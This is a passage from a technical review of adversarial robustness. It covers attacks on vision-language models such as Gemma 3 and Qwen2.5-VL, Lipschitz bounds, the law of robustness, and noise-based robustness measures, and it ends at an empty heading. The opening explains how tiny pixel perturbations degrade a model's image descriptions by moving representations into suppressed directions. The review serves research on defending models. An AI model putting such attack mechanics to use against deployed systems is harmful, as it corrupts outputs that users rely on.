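Attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can move internal representations towards directions that the next layer weakens rather than amplifies. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 with changes of at most 0.005 per pixel value. They examined how the representations of attacked images aligned with the singular vectors of the next layer. In some layers, the attacks increased alignment with the ten directions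 that the layer weakened most, while alignment with the ten that it amplified most stayed the same or fell.

When Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL's representations towards the weakened directions, its image descriptions deteriorated much more than when they steered towards the amplified ones. They suggest that the attack succeeds by moving information about the image into directions that the next layer suppresses.

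The finding is consistent with steep directions in the input. The attack changes the pixels only slightly, so the earlier layers must still turn that into a substantial change in the representation. The next layer can then do damage by losing information as well as by amplifying an error. A search for large singular values in every layer would miss the information loss. The comparison between models is less clear. LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of layers with a near-zero singular value than Qwen2.5-VL, yet the steered attack outperformed other attacks by a wider margin on Qwen2.5-VL.

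### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, and some describe stages of the same process. Random weights create steep slopes before training, and some of those slopes can survive training because of unused dimensions. Training may add sensitivity to predictive features, and concentrated layers may amplify those features. The explanations predict different locations for the sensitive directions and different ways to weaken them.

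| Proposed source | Expected directions | Change that should reduce the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover random weights | Outside the data's subspace, different for each initialization | Smaller initial weights or more weight decay |
| Predictive but fragile features | Informative about the label, shared between networks | Training data without those features |
| Concentrated singular values | Dominant directions of the layers, often shared between images | More even singular values at the same Frobenius norm |

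Some existing experiments can't separate the general explanation based on random initial weights from the narrower one based on unused dimensions. The enlarged images that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used still lie in a subspace of 3,072 dimensions, however many pixels they have, so the growth of the slopes with image size fits both explanations.

Attacks that transfer between networks are more informative. Leftover weights from independent initializations should point in unrelated directions, so a perturbation that relies on them should lose most of its effect on another network. Johnson and Rim trained two MNIST networks with the same defence but different initial weights. A direct attack on one network reduced its accuracy by 4.59 percentage points, and perturbations computed for the other network reduced it by 2.25 points. About half the effect transferred, more than we would expect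 if leftover weights were the only cause. The shared part could come from predictive features or from a bias of the training method, and one pair of MNIST networks isn't enough to tell which.

A more decisive experiment would train many networks on the same images from different initial weights and split each network's gradients into parts inside and outside the main directions of the data. Steepness outside those directions would support the leftover-weights account if it differed between networks and disappeared with smaller initial weights. Any steepness that persisted would need another explanation. Repeating the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues separately with the shared and unshared parts of the perturbations would then test whether a new network can learn anything about the correct labels from the shared part.

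## Average slope and steepest slope across inputs

At a single input, the worst small perturbation changes a classifier's margin √d times as much as a typical random one of the same size, where d is the input dimension. Across inputs, however, the average slope and the steepest slope can differ by any factor, because a network can be nearly flat at almost every input and extremely steep at a few.

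### Four measures in order

Take a function $f$ with one output, such as a margin, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient at input $x$. The length of $g(x)$ is the slope in the steepest direction. (With several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian takes its place.) The mean squared slope over a data distribution is

$$S^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|g(x)\|^2 .$$

Mathematicians call $S^2$ the Dirichlet energy and $S$ a Sobolev seminorm. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) uses $S$ as its measure of robustness.

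The other three measures are maxima. The first is the largest slope over a sample of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The local Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}_A(f)$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region $A$ around the data, and the global constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ covers all possible inputs. An average can't exceed a maximum, and a larger region can only contain steeper places, so

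$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|g(x_i)\|^2}\;\le\;\max_i\|g(x_i)\|\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}_A(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}(f).$$

The first inequality is guaranteed only if the average and the maximum are taken over the same sample. When $S$ is computed over the whole distribution, it can exceed the largest slope in a small sample if that sample misses a steep region.

$S$ is an average over inputs, but at each input it measures the slope in the worst-case direction. Dohmatob and Bietti prove this by letting an attacker move every input by up to $\delta$ in whichever direction changes the output most. The root mean square change in output, divided by $\delta$, approaches $S$ as $\delta$ shrinks to zero.

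### A narrow bump

Suppose that $f$ is zero everywhere except for a cone-shaped bump of height $h$ and radius $w$ around some point. The slope is $h/w$ inside the bump and zero outside. The bump therefore adds $(h/w)^2$ to the mean squared slope, times the share of inputs that fall inside it. If the data have a roughly constant density there, that share is proportional to $w^d$, so the addition is proportional to

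$$\frac{h^2}{w^2}\cdot w^d = h^2\,w^{d-2}.$$

With one input dimension, narrowing a bump without changing its height increases the mean squared slope. With two, the width makes no difference. With three or more, the bump's contribution to the mean approaches zero as it narrows, even though its slope grows without limit. For inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a bump of height 1 and radius 0.1 has a slope of 10 and adds 0.42 to the mean squared slope. At a radius of 0.01, the slope is 100, but the bump adds only 0.042.

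In 3,072 dimensions, even a wide bump adds little to the average. A ball of radius 0.5 at the centre of the cube touches every face but fills only about $10^{-4390}$ of the volume. But real images don't fill the cube evenly. If they lie near a $k$-dimensional surface that contains the bump, the exponent is $k-2$ instead of $d-2$. The bump's contribution to the average still vanishes when $k$ is above 2, but much more slowly.

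### A quadratic function

A function can also have a large gap between average and maximum without any sharp features. Let $f(x) = \tfrac12 x^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ is a symmetric matrix and the inputs spread evenly over the sphere of radius 1. The gradient is $Bx$. A random input has an average squared component of $1/d$ along each eigenvector of $B$, which gives

$$S = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \max_{\|x\|=1}\|g(x)\| = \|B\|_2 .$$

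The slope is steepest at the input that points along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. The ratio of the steepest slope to $S$ is $\sqrt{d/r}$, where $r$ is the stable rank of $B$. This is the same formula as in the comparison of attacks with noise at a single input, because the input here plays the role of the random perturbation. Dohmatob and Bietti use the same example with Gaussian inputs, which are about $\sqrt d$ long. This makes both slopes $\sqrt d$ times as large and leaves their ratio unchanged.

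If $B$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and $d$ is 3,072, then averaging over inputs and averaging over directions each reduce the measured sensitivity by a factor of 55. The table gives the root mean square change in output per unit of perturbation length.

| | Average over inputs | Steepest input |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Steepest direction | 0.018 | 1 |

If $B$ is the identity matrix instead, the slope is 1 at every input, so the two columns agree and only the choice of direction matters.

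### Sampling an average and searching for a maximum

In this example, where only one eigenvalue is nonzero, a thousand random inputs typically give the mean squared slope to within about 5%. Random sampling is a poor way to find the maximum, because the steepest slope among a million random inputs is only about 0.09, and the true maximum is about 11 times larger. Power iteration finds the steepest input in one step from almost any starting point.

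Sampling can fail for averages too, when a small fraction of inputs contributes most of the total. In three dimensions, the bump of radius 0.01 covers about 0.0004% of the cube. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 96% chance of missing the bump, in which case the estimated mean squared slope is zero.

In a deep network, a search is not guaranteed to find the input with the steepest slope. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for every network would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. In practice,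 researchers compute lower and upper bounds on the constant. The slope at any input gives a lower bound, but an upper bound needs an argument that covers all inputs.

### Bounds 40 orders of magnitude apart

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives this bound by noting that the first layer can multiply the size of a perturbation by at most its constant, the second layer can multiply the result by at most its own, and so on. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

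The product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it amplifies most onto the direction the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers multiply both inputs by 1.

Such errors multiply with depth, and so do errors in the constants. Luo and colleagues correct two constants that earlier papers had given as 1. The correct values are 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, the sigmoid correction lowers the upper bound by a factor of about a million.

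Khromov and Singh compared two bounds on the steepest slope of ResNet50. The upper bound was the product of its per-layer bounds, and the lower bound was the largest slope over 200,000 ImageNet images. The two were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Overestimating each of 50 layers by a factor of 6.3 would be enough to produce that gap. Even before training, the upper bound was about $10^{27}$.

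Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant for realistic inputs is close to the lower bound. Part of their evidence is a toy classifier with two inputs and three classes. Its steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points covering the whole domain, while the product upper bound was 389.1. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points.

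Blending the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes in random proportions gave a million new inputs. In a ResNet18, the slopes at these blends were larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 networks also raised the lower bound on the steepest slope only slightly.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that the upper bound describes how the network behaves near real images. It is weaker evidence that the lower bound is close to the true maximum. A million points densely cover the toy classifier's two-dimensional input space, but in the quadratic example, which has 3,072 dimensions, a million random points miss the steepest input. Neither blending images nor attacking the loss searches directly for steeper slopes. The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, it requires a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns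 for each of the 1.2 million training images, and Khromov and Singh estimate that this takes almost as much computation as training the network.

### Tighter upper bounds

Researchers who want a guarantee need a tighter upper bound. The tightest general method that runs in polynomial time is LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU is always between 0 and 1. It assigns a weight to every hidden unit and searches for the weights that give the smallest bound. This search is too slow for very large networks. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the search by calculating one weight per layer from a formula.

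In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) derived further formulas, some of which give each unit its own weight. For the two layers that cancel each other, with ReLU units between them, the product bound is 100, ECLipsE-Fast gives 70.7, and one of Syed and Hu's formulas, which computes each unit's weight from a row sum of a matrix, gives the exact value of 1. The example's diagonal matrices favour that formula. None of the formulas always gives the tightest bound, so the practical approach is to compute several and keep the smallest. Syed and Hu report that their bounds improve on ECLipsE-Fast in their experiments.

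The ECLipsE-Fast formula can reduce the product bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ per hidden layer. With 49 hidden layers, the total reduction is at most a factor of about 24 million, or seven orders of magnitude, so a gap of 40 orders would still be more than 30. Formulas with separate weights for each unit don't have this limit, but they aren't guaranteed to close the gap.

Self-attention layers in transformers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the slope can keep growing as the inputs grow, as it does for a quadratic function. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large, so Khromov and Singh could report only lower bounds for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

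### The law of robustness

Although nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly, theory can sometimes give a minimum for it from the training task alone. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the best-known result of this kind in 2021 and called it the universal law of robustness. It concerns functions that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. Let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the squared error that comes from label noise, which no function can avoid on new data. If a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

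$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The law assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry. For inputs with a typical length of 1, isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its mean by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

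The proof is a counting argument. If a function $f$ fits the labels below the noise level, its values $f(x_i)$ must correlate with the label noise by about $\varepsilon$. For one fixed function, these values vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$, and averaging over $n$ independent examples reduces the chance correlation to about $L/\sqrt{nd}$. The probability that it reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most about $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2}$, apart from constants. A class with $p$ bounded parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit this well, $p$ must be at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, which rearranges to the law, $L \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$.

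If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images satisfied the assumptions, a network with 50,000 parameters that fitted noisy labels would need a Lipschitz constant of order 55. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 would require about 150 million parameters. The factor of $d$ can be interpreted by considering a function that fits $n$ arbitrary labels by placing a wide bump at each training input. Random inputs in high dimensions are far apart, so the bumps can have gentle slopes, but each needs $d$ numbers to specify its position.

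These figures show how the minimum scales, but they don't guarantee a value for a real network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. Even with the most favourable values (labels between −1 and 1 and a concentration constant of 1), its minimum for data the size of CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only when the class has fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so a better proof might give a useful minimum.

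Experiments are consistent with the direction of the law. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Among the networks large enough to fit these labels, those with many more parameters had smaller lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The bounds are not enough to determine whether the decline follows $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

### How far the law extends

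The law can fail without a limit on parameter size, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks that violate it. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the law holds without this limit for two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation function. Such a network with $m$ hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, as Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured.

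A two-layer ReLU network's function bends only along flat surfaces, at most one per hidden unit. Bends along different surfaces can't cancel, so a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ has no bend sharper than $2L$, however large its weights. This limits the number of noticeably different functions, so the counting argument applies again. Shmalo also constructed a network with $2n$ hidden units that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 when the inputs are well separated in high dimensions. In that setting, one hidden unit per example is therefore necessary and sufficient, up to a constant and the logarithmic factor.

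Peter extended the law to functions with $K$ outputs. If each output has its own Lipschitz constant, the square root of the sum of their squares has the same lower bound as the constant of a single output. For the usual Lipschitz constant, the lower bound is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or about 3.2 for ten outputs, unless the label noise is independent of the input. Peter also showed that when the data come from several groups with different degrees of concentration, the bound depends on the average of the groups' concentration constants instead of the worst one.

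The factor of $d$ depends on isoperimetry, which researchers have not established for real images. Without assuming it, Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a lower bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded data, but this bound is weak for a network with more parameters than examples. Their other lower bound, of order $n^{1/d}$, doesn't depend on $p$. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same order by analysing the loss under attack instead of the ordinary loss. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0035, so at this size it barely changes with the number of examples. If images lie near a surface with few dimensions, the relevant $d$ is smaller, which strengthens the $n^{1/d}$ bound but weakens the law that assumes isoperimetry.

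A large network does not necessarily reach the minimum. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random features models, which are random networks with only the last layer trained. By the researchers' sensitivity measure, these models remain sensitive no matter how many parameters they have.

### The case for the mean slope

Dohmatob and Bietti object to using the Lipschitz constant as a measure of robustness. A large constant may come from a single steep place that hardly any input is near, as in the bump example. A large mean slope, by contrast, implies that an attacker can change the output substantially by slightly perturbing inputs drawn from the data. This objection applies to the law of robustness, which guarantees that some pair of inputs has a steep slope between them but does not establish how common such pairs are.

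They also found that steep slopes don't require noisy labels. In their setting, a two-layer network learns a quadratic function $x^{\top}Bx$, plus a constant, from unlimited noise-free examples with Gaussian inputs. The activation function is also quadratic. A fully trained network with $m$ hidden units learns the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $B$ and their directions. Let $F$ be their share of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. Relative to the target function,

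$$\text{mean squared slope} = F, \qquad \text{test error} = 1 - F .$$

A network with $F = 0.6$ has 60% of the target's mean squared slope and an error of 40%. Adding hidden units reduces the error and increases the slope by the same amount, until the network is as steep as the target. The law of robustness predicts that larger networks can fit noise more smoothly, but here there is no noise, and small networks are smooth only because they have not learned the whole function.

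A different kind of training in the same setting changes the hidden weights so little that a linear approximation describes the network. The network then retains the random function it computed before training. Dohmatob and Bietti proved that this leftover function increases the mean squared slope without changing the test error. Simulations with 450 inputs, up to 1,500 hidden units and a million examples matched the predictions.

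### Fitting noise with almost no average slope

The main argument for the Lipschitz constant is that it gives a guarantee at every input. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by $L$ can change the prediction. $S$ alone guarantees only that at most 1% of inputs have a slope above $10S$, and it does not limit the slope a short distance from each input.

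A small change to the bump example makes this weakness severe. Given $n$ random inputs with random labels of 1 or −1, the new function uses only three of each input's coordinates. It has a bump of radius $w$ at each of the $n$ resulting points in three-dimensional space, with height equal to the label. If the bumps are too narrow to overlap, the function fits every label exactly. It needs about $4n$ numbers, three for each bump's position and one for its height.

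In three dimensions, each bump adds an amount proportional to $w$ to the mean squared slope. The total over all $n$ bumps is proportional to $nw$, which goes to zero as the bumps narrow, while the Lipschitz constant $1/w$ grows without limit. About $4n$ parameters are therefore enough to fit pure noise with an average slope near zero, however large $d$ is, so the law of robustness has no counterpart for the mean slope.

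Yet this function is very easy to attack. A typical new input lies outside every bump, where the slope is zero, but the function depends on only three coordinates, so an attacker only has to reach a bump in three dimensions. With 50,000 random inputs of length 1 and 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation about 0.001 long is usually enough to change the output from 0 to 1 or −1. The Lipschitz constant reflects this danger, while the mean slope does not. However, the Lipschitz constant is also large for a single narrow bump that depends on all 3,072 coordinates, even though almost no input is at risk.

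### Averaging the distance to the boundary

In both examples, the useful measure is how far a typical input is from a change in the output. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures this with class stability, the adversarial distance averaged over the data, and proves a law of robustness for it. Like $S$, class stability is a worst case over directions and an average over inputs, but it accounts for perturbations of any size.

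The distance to the decision boundary also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the mean slope and the Lipschitz constant by 10, but it doesn't change any predictions or the distance to the boundary.

Their law applies to a finite set of classifiers, and $p$ is the logarithm of their number, which corresponds roughly to the number of parameters. Suppose that a classifier's training error is lower by $\varepsilon$ than the lowest error that any classifier in the set achieves on new data. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, and with $p$ at least $n$, its mean adversarial distance in high dimensions is at most of order

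$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} .$$

With as many parameters as examples, typical inputs of length 1 are therefore within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the boundary. A mean distance that does not shrink with $d$ requires about $nd$ parameters, as in the original law. This answers part of Dohmatob and Bietti's objection, because the vulnerability now affects inputs on average, whereas under the original law it could be confined to a single steep place. For infinite sets of classifiers, von Berg and colleagues had to use a different measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which a single steep place can again make small.

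Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used networks of various widths, trained to at least 99% accuracy on the training images, and attacked each image with increasingly large perturbations. The average perturbation size needed to change the prediction rose with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the law, but the attacks can overestimate the true distances and never underestimate them, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. The experiments therefore support the trend with network size more strongly than the predicted rate.

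## Measures that lie between the average and the worst case

The distance to the nearest error doesn't measure how much of the space around an image is misclassified. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) illustrates this with two inputs that both have errors within the same distance. The classifier is right at 99% of the points near the first input, but at only 1% of those near the second. An attack can succeed on both, but random noise causes many more errors around the second.

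The mean loss under noise has the opposite weakness, because an error that occurs once in a million noise draws barely affects it. Researchers have proposed several measures between these two, and most have a setting that controls how much weight rare, damaging perturbations get.

### Raising the loss to a power

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, replace the mean loss over random perturbations with a $q$-norm:

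$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$, the norm is the mean loss. Larger values of $q$ give high losses more weight, and as $q$ grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest loss the noise can cause.

Suppose that a share $p$ of perturbations causes a loss of 10 and the rest cause none. The norm is then $10\,p^{1/q}$. If $p$ is one in a million, the norm is 0.00001 at $q=1$, 2.5 at $q=10$ and 8.7 at $q=100$. In high dimensions, $p$ can be far smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise twice as long as the distance to a flat boundary, $p$ is at most about $10^{-192}$. With that share, the norm is 0.12 at $q=100$ and 6.4 at $q=1000$, so a value of $q$ that brings the norm close to the worst case for one kind of perturbation can leave it far below the worst case for another.

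Random sampling can't estimate the norm when $q$ is large. The estimate from $m$ draws always lies between the largest sampled loss and $m^{-1/q}$ times that loss. With 500 draws and $q=1000$, these limits are less than 1% apart, so the estimate is practically the largest of the 500 sampled losses, and a higher $q$ can barely raise it.

Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead, which relies on the identity

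$$\ln\|L\|_q = \frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ln L\big]\,dt .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over perturbations, each weighted by its probability under the noise multiplied by $L^t$. At $t=0$ the perturbations are ordinary noise, and as $t$ rises they concentrate where the loss is high. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses at the perturbations drawn as $t$ rises. The sampler reaches regions of high loss by following the loss gradient with some randomness, so it works partly like an attack.

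The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 networks, with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value.

| Training | Random draws, q = 1000 | Path sampling, q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.216 | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With noise | 0.756 | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.761 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

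For the ordinary network at $q=1000$, path sampling gives an estimate about four times as high as random sampling does. The higher estimate is more credible because random sampling underestimates the norm on average. The ranking of the networks depends on $q$. The noise-trained network has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, while the adversarially trained network has the lowest at $q=100$ and above.

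Even at $q=1000$, the ordinary network's norm is far below its loss under attack, probably because the input has so many dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which can be described with only a few numbers. For these changes, path sampling at $q=1000$ gave 4.889 for an ordinary network, close to the largest loss they found, 5.625, while random sampling gave 3.865.

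The norm is hard to interpret because it combines how often the network fails with how badly. At $q=10$, a loss of 1 under every perturbation gives a norm of 1, and so does a loss of 10 under one perturbation in ten billion and no loss under the rest. An engineer who needs to limit how often the network fails can't determine that frequency from the norm alone.

### Tolerating a share of failures

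Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a limit on that frequency directly. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the network misclassifies input $x$ under random noise. For a tolerance $\tau$, their measure is the share of inputs that meet it:

$$A(\tau) = P_x\big[\mu(x)\le\tau\big].$$

At $\tau=0$, an input passes only if the noise has zero probability of causing an error, which is almost the same as the adversarial requirement. As $\tau$ approaches 1, an input fails only if nearly every draw of the noise causes an error.

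A different summary is the mean of $\mu(x)$ over all inputs, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) use in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. The mean is 5% if noise causes an error in 5% of draws at every image, and also if noise always causes an error at one image in 20 and never at the others. With a tolerance of 1%, no image passes in the first case and 95% pass in the second, so the mean does not determine how many images pass.

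A count of passing inputs has no useful gradient, so Robey and colleagues train on the average loss over the worst share $\tau$ of draws. This is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

$$\min_\alpha\;\Big\{\alpha + \frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(L-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\alpha$ is the loss that only a share $\tau$ of draws exceeds, and the second term adds the average excess above it. At $\tau=1$ the result is the mean loss, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it approaches the maximum. In practice, lowering $\tau$ can't take the measure all the way to the maximum, because with 100 draws per image, any share below 1% selects the worst of those draws.

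Robey and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value and with gradient attacks under the same limit.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy in noise | Images within 10% tolerance | Images within 1% tolerance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On the worst share of draws | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
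| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

The network trained on the worst draws was right at least 99% of the time on 88.55% of images, yet the attack defeated it on almost all of them. A flat boundary can explain both results. If the boundary is 0.042 from the image, this noise crosses it only 1% of the time, but the attack can move the image by up to 1.74. Reducing the failure probability to one in 60 million draws would require a distance of only 0.1.

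In a theoretical analysis, Robey and colleagues studied linear classifiers for two classes with normally distributed inputs and noise of limited Euclidean length. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy from meeting it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, but at zero tolerance the loss doesn't shrink. They see this as an advantage over adversarial training, which can sacrifice accuracy to guard against very rare perturbations. But the same geometry also shrinks the protection, since a random perturbation of fixed length moves the input towards the boundary by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length.

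### Estimating rare failures

A strict tolerance is also difficult to check. Estimating a failure probability to within about 10% requires around 100 observed failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb that a probability of $10^{-r}$ requires $10^{r+2}$ random draws. For one failure in a million, that is 100 million runs of the network for a single image.

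Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce this cost by breaking a rare failure into a series of more common events. Let $u$ be the highest competing score minus the score of the original class, so that the prediction changes when $u$ reaches zero. With levels $-\infty = \ell_0 < \ell_1 < \dots < \ell_K = 0$, the failure probability is

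$$P(u\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(u\ge \ell_k \,\big|\, u\ge \ell_{k-1}\big).$$

The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, starts with ordinary random draws. It keeps the draws closest to failure, say the top 10%, and sets the next level at the lowest value of $u$ among them. It then copies these draws until the sample is back to full size, and moves each copy by random steps that keep it at or above the level. Repeating this 12 times is enough to reach failures whose probability is $10^{-12}$. The method needs no gradients and also produces examples of the failures. If no failure is possible, it would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the estimated failure probability falls below a chosen threshold. Stopping there gives statistical evidence that failures are rarer than the threshold, but doesn't prove that there are none.

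Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, first calculate a region large enough to contain all the failures. They then use importance sampling, drawing more often from that region and correcting for this in the average. Webb and colleagues avoid importance sampling because it works poorly in high dimensions.

Han and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a linear approximation. For two classes, a margin $m$ with gradient $g$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the failure probability is about $\Phi(-m/(s\|g\|))$, which is the flat-boundary formula with $m/\|g\|$ as the distance. With more classes, adding the probabilities for each competing class would count some draws more than once, because a noisy image can cross several boundaries at once. They therefore use a joint normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

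A second version of their method averages the margins and slopes over a few noisy copies of the image, which makes the approximation more accurate for larger noise. Five copies were enough, whereas direct sampling needed around 10,000 draws. Processing 50 CIFAR-10 images on a GPU took about 20 minutes with direct sampling, 6 seconds with the averaged approximation and 2 seconds with the simple one. Both versions lose accuracy as the noise grows, especially in networks with strongly curved boundaries. Because 10,000 random draws served as the reference, the comparison can't measure how accurate the approximations are for failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

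### Biasing the noise towards an attack

Another way to connect noise and attacks is to start with a successful attack and randomise its direction. Rossolini does this with a measure called directional perturbation risk. If $v$ is the direction of the attack, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 on every input value, the perturbation is

$$\delta = r\,\frac{k v+z}{\|k v+z\|}.$$

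The measure is the share of random perturbations, biased toward the attack direction $v$, that cause an error. The perturbations have the same size $r$ as the attack, and $k$ sets the strength of the bias. At $k=0$ the perturbation is unbiased noise, and as $k$ grows without limit, it approaches the attack itself. If size is measured as Euclidean length, the component along $v$ is on average about $k/\sqrt{d+k^2}$ of the perturbation's length, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet images, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so this share is 5% at $k=20$ and 71% at $k=388$. Rossolini proposes $k=d^{1/4}$, or about 20 for ImageNet, as a reference value that is still close to ordinary noise.

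In tests on 2,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, a standard 20-step gradient attack succeeded against a ResNet-50 on essentially every image. Noise of the same size caused an error only 1.5% of the time with $k$ at its reference value of about 20, and the error rate reached 25% only when $k$ was 244. For a vision transformer, the error rate was 0.9% at the reference value and reached 25% when $k$ was 379.

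Rossolini concludes that strong attacks mostly exploit narrow, brittle failures. However, a large $k$ doesn't require the error region to be narrow. Suppose that a Euclidean attack of length $e$ points straight at a flat boundary at distance $\rho$. As long as $k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the biased noise causes an error with a probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(k-\sqrt d\,\frac{\rho}{e}\right).$$

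If the boundary is at 18% of the attack's length, $k$ must be about 69 to reach an error rate of 25%, even though everything beyond the boundary, half of the space, is misclassified. Rossolini measured a $k$ of 68 for the 20-step attack on the ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 1. The agreement shows that narrow error regions aren't needed to explain the result. It doesn't show that the boundaries are flat, because the measured rate is an average over images at different distances from the boundary.

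The value of 244 under the per-pixel limit is higher partly because the measure scales the noise by its largest change to any pixel value. In Gaussian noise across the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, the largest change is about 4.6 times the typical one. Noise with a largest change of 4/255 therefore typically changes a value by less than 1/255, while a gradient attack can change most values by the full 4/255. The noise is thus much shorter in Euclidean length than such an attack.

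The result also depends on which attack is used to find the direction. A one-step attack on the same ResNet-50 succeeded less often, on 92.9% of images, but noise biased towards its direction caused errors 9.4% of the time at the reference value. The measure is therefore useful for comparing attacks, but the result for one attack can't be taken as a measure of the whole network.

Rossolini also compared attacks with searches that tried up to 700,000 unbiased random perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Even the largest searches found errors on substantially fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation sizes. In the flat-boundary model, trying more perturbations helps so little because, for an input with as many dimensions as an ImageNet image, even the best of 700,000 typically has only about 1.2% of its length pointing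 towards the boundary.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

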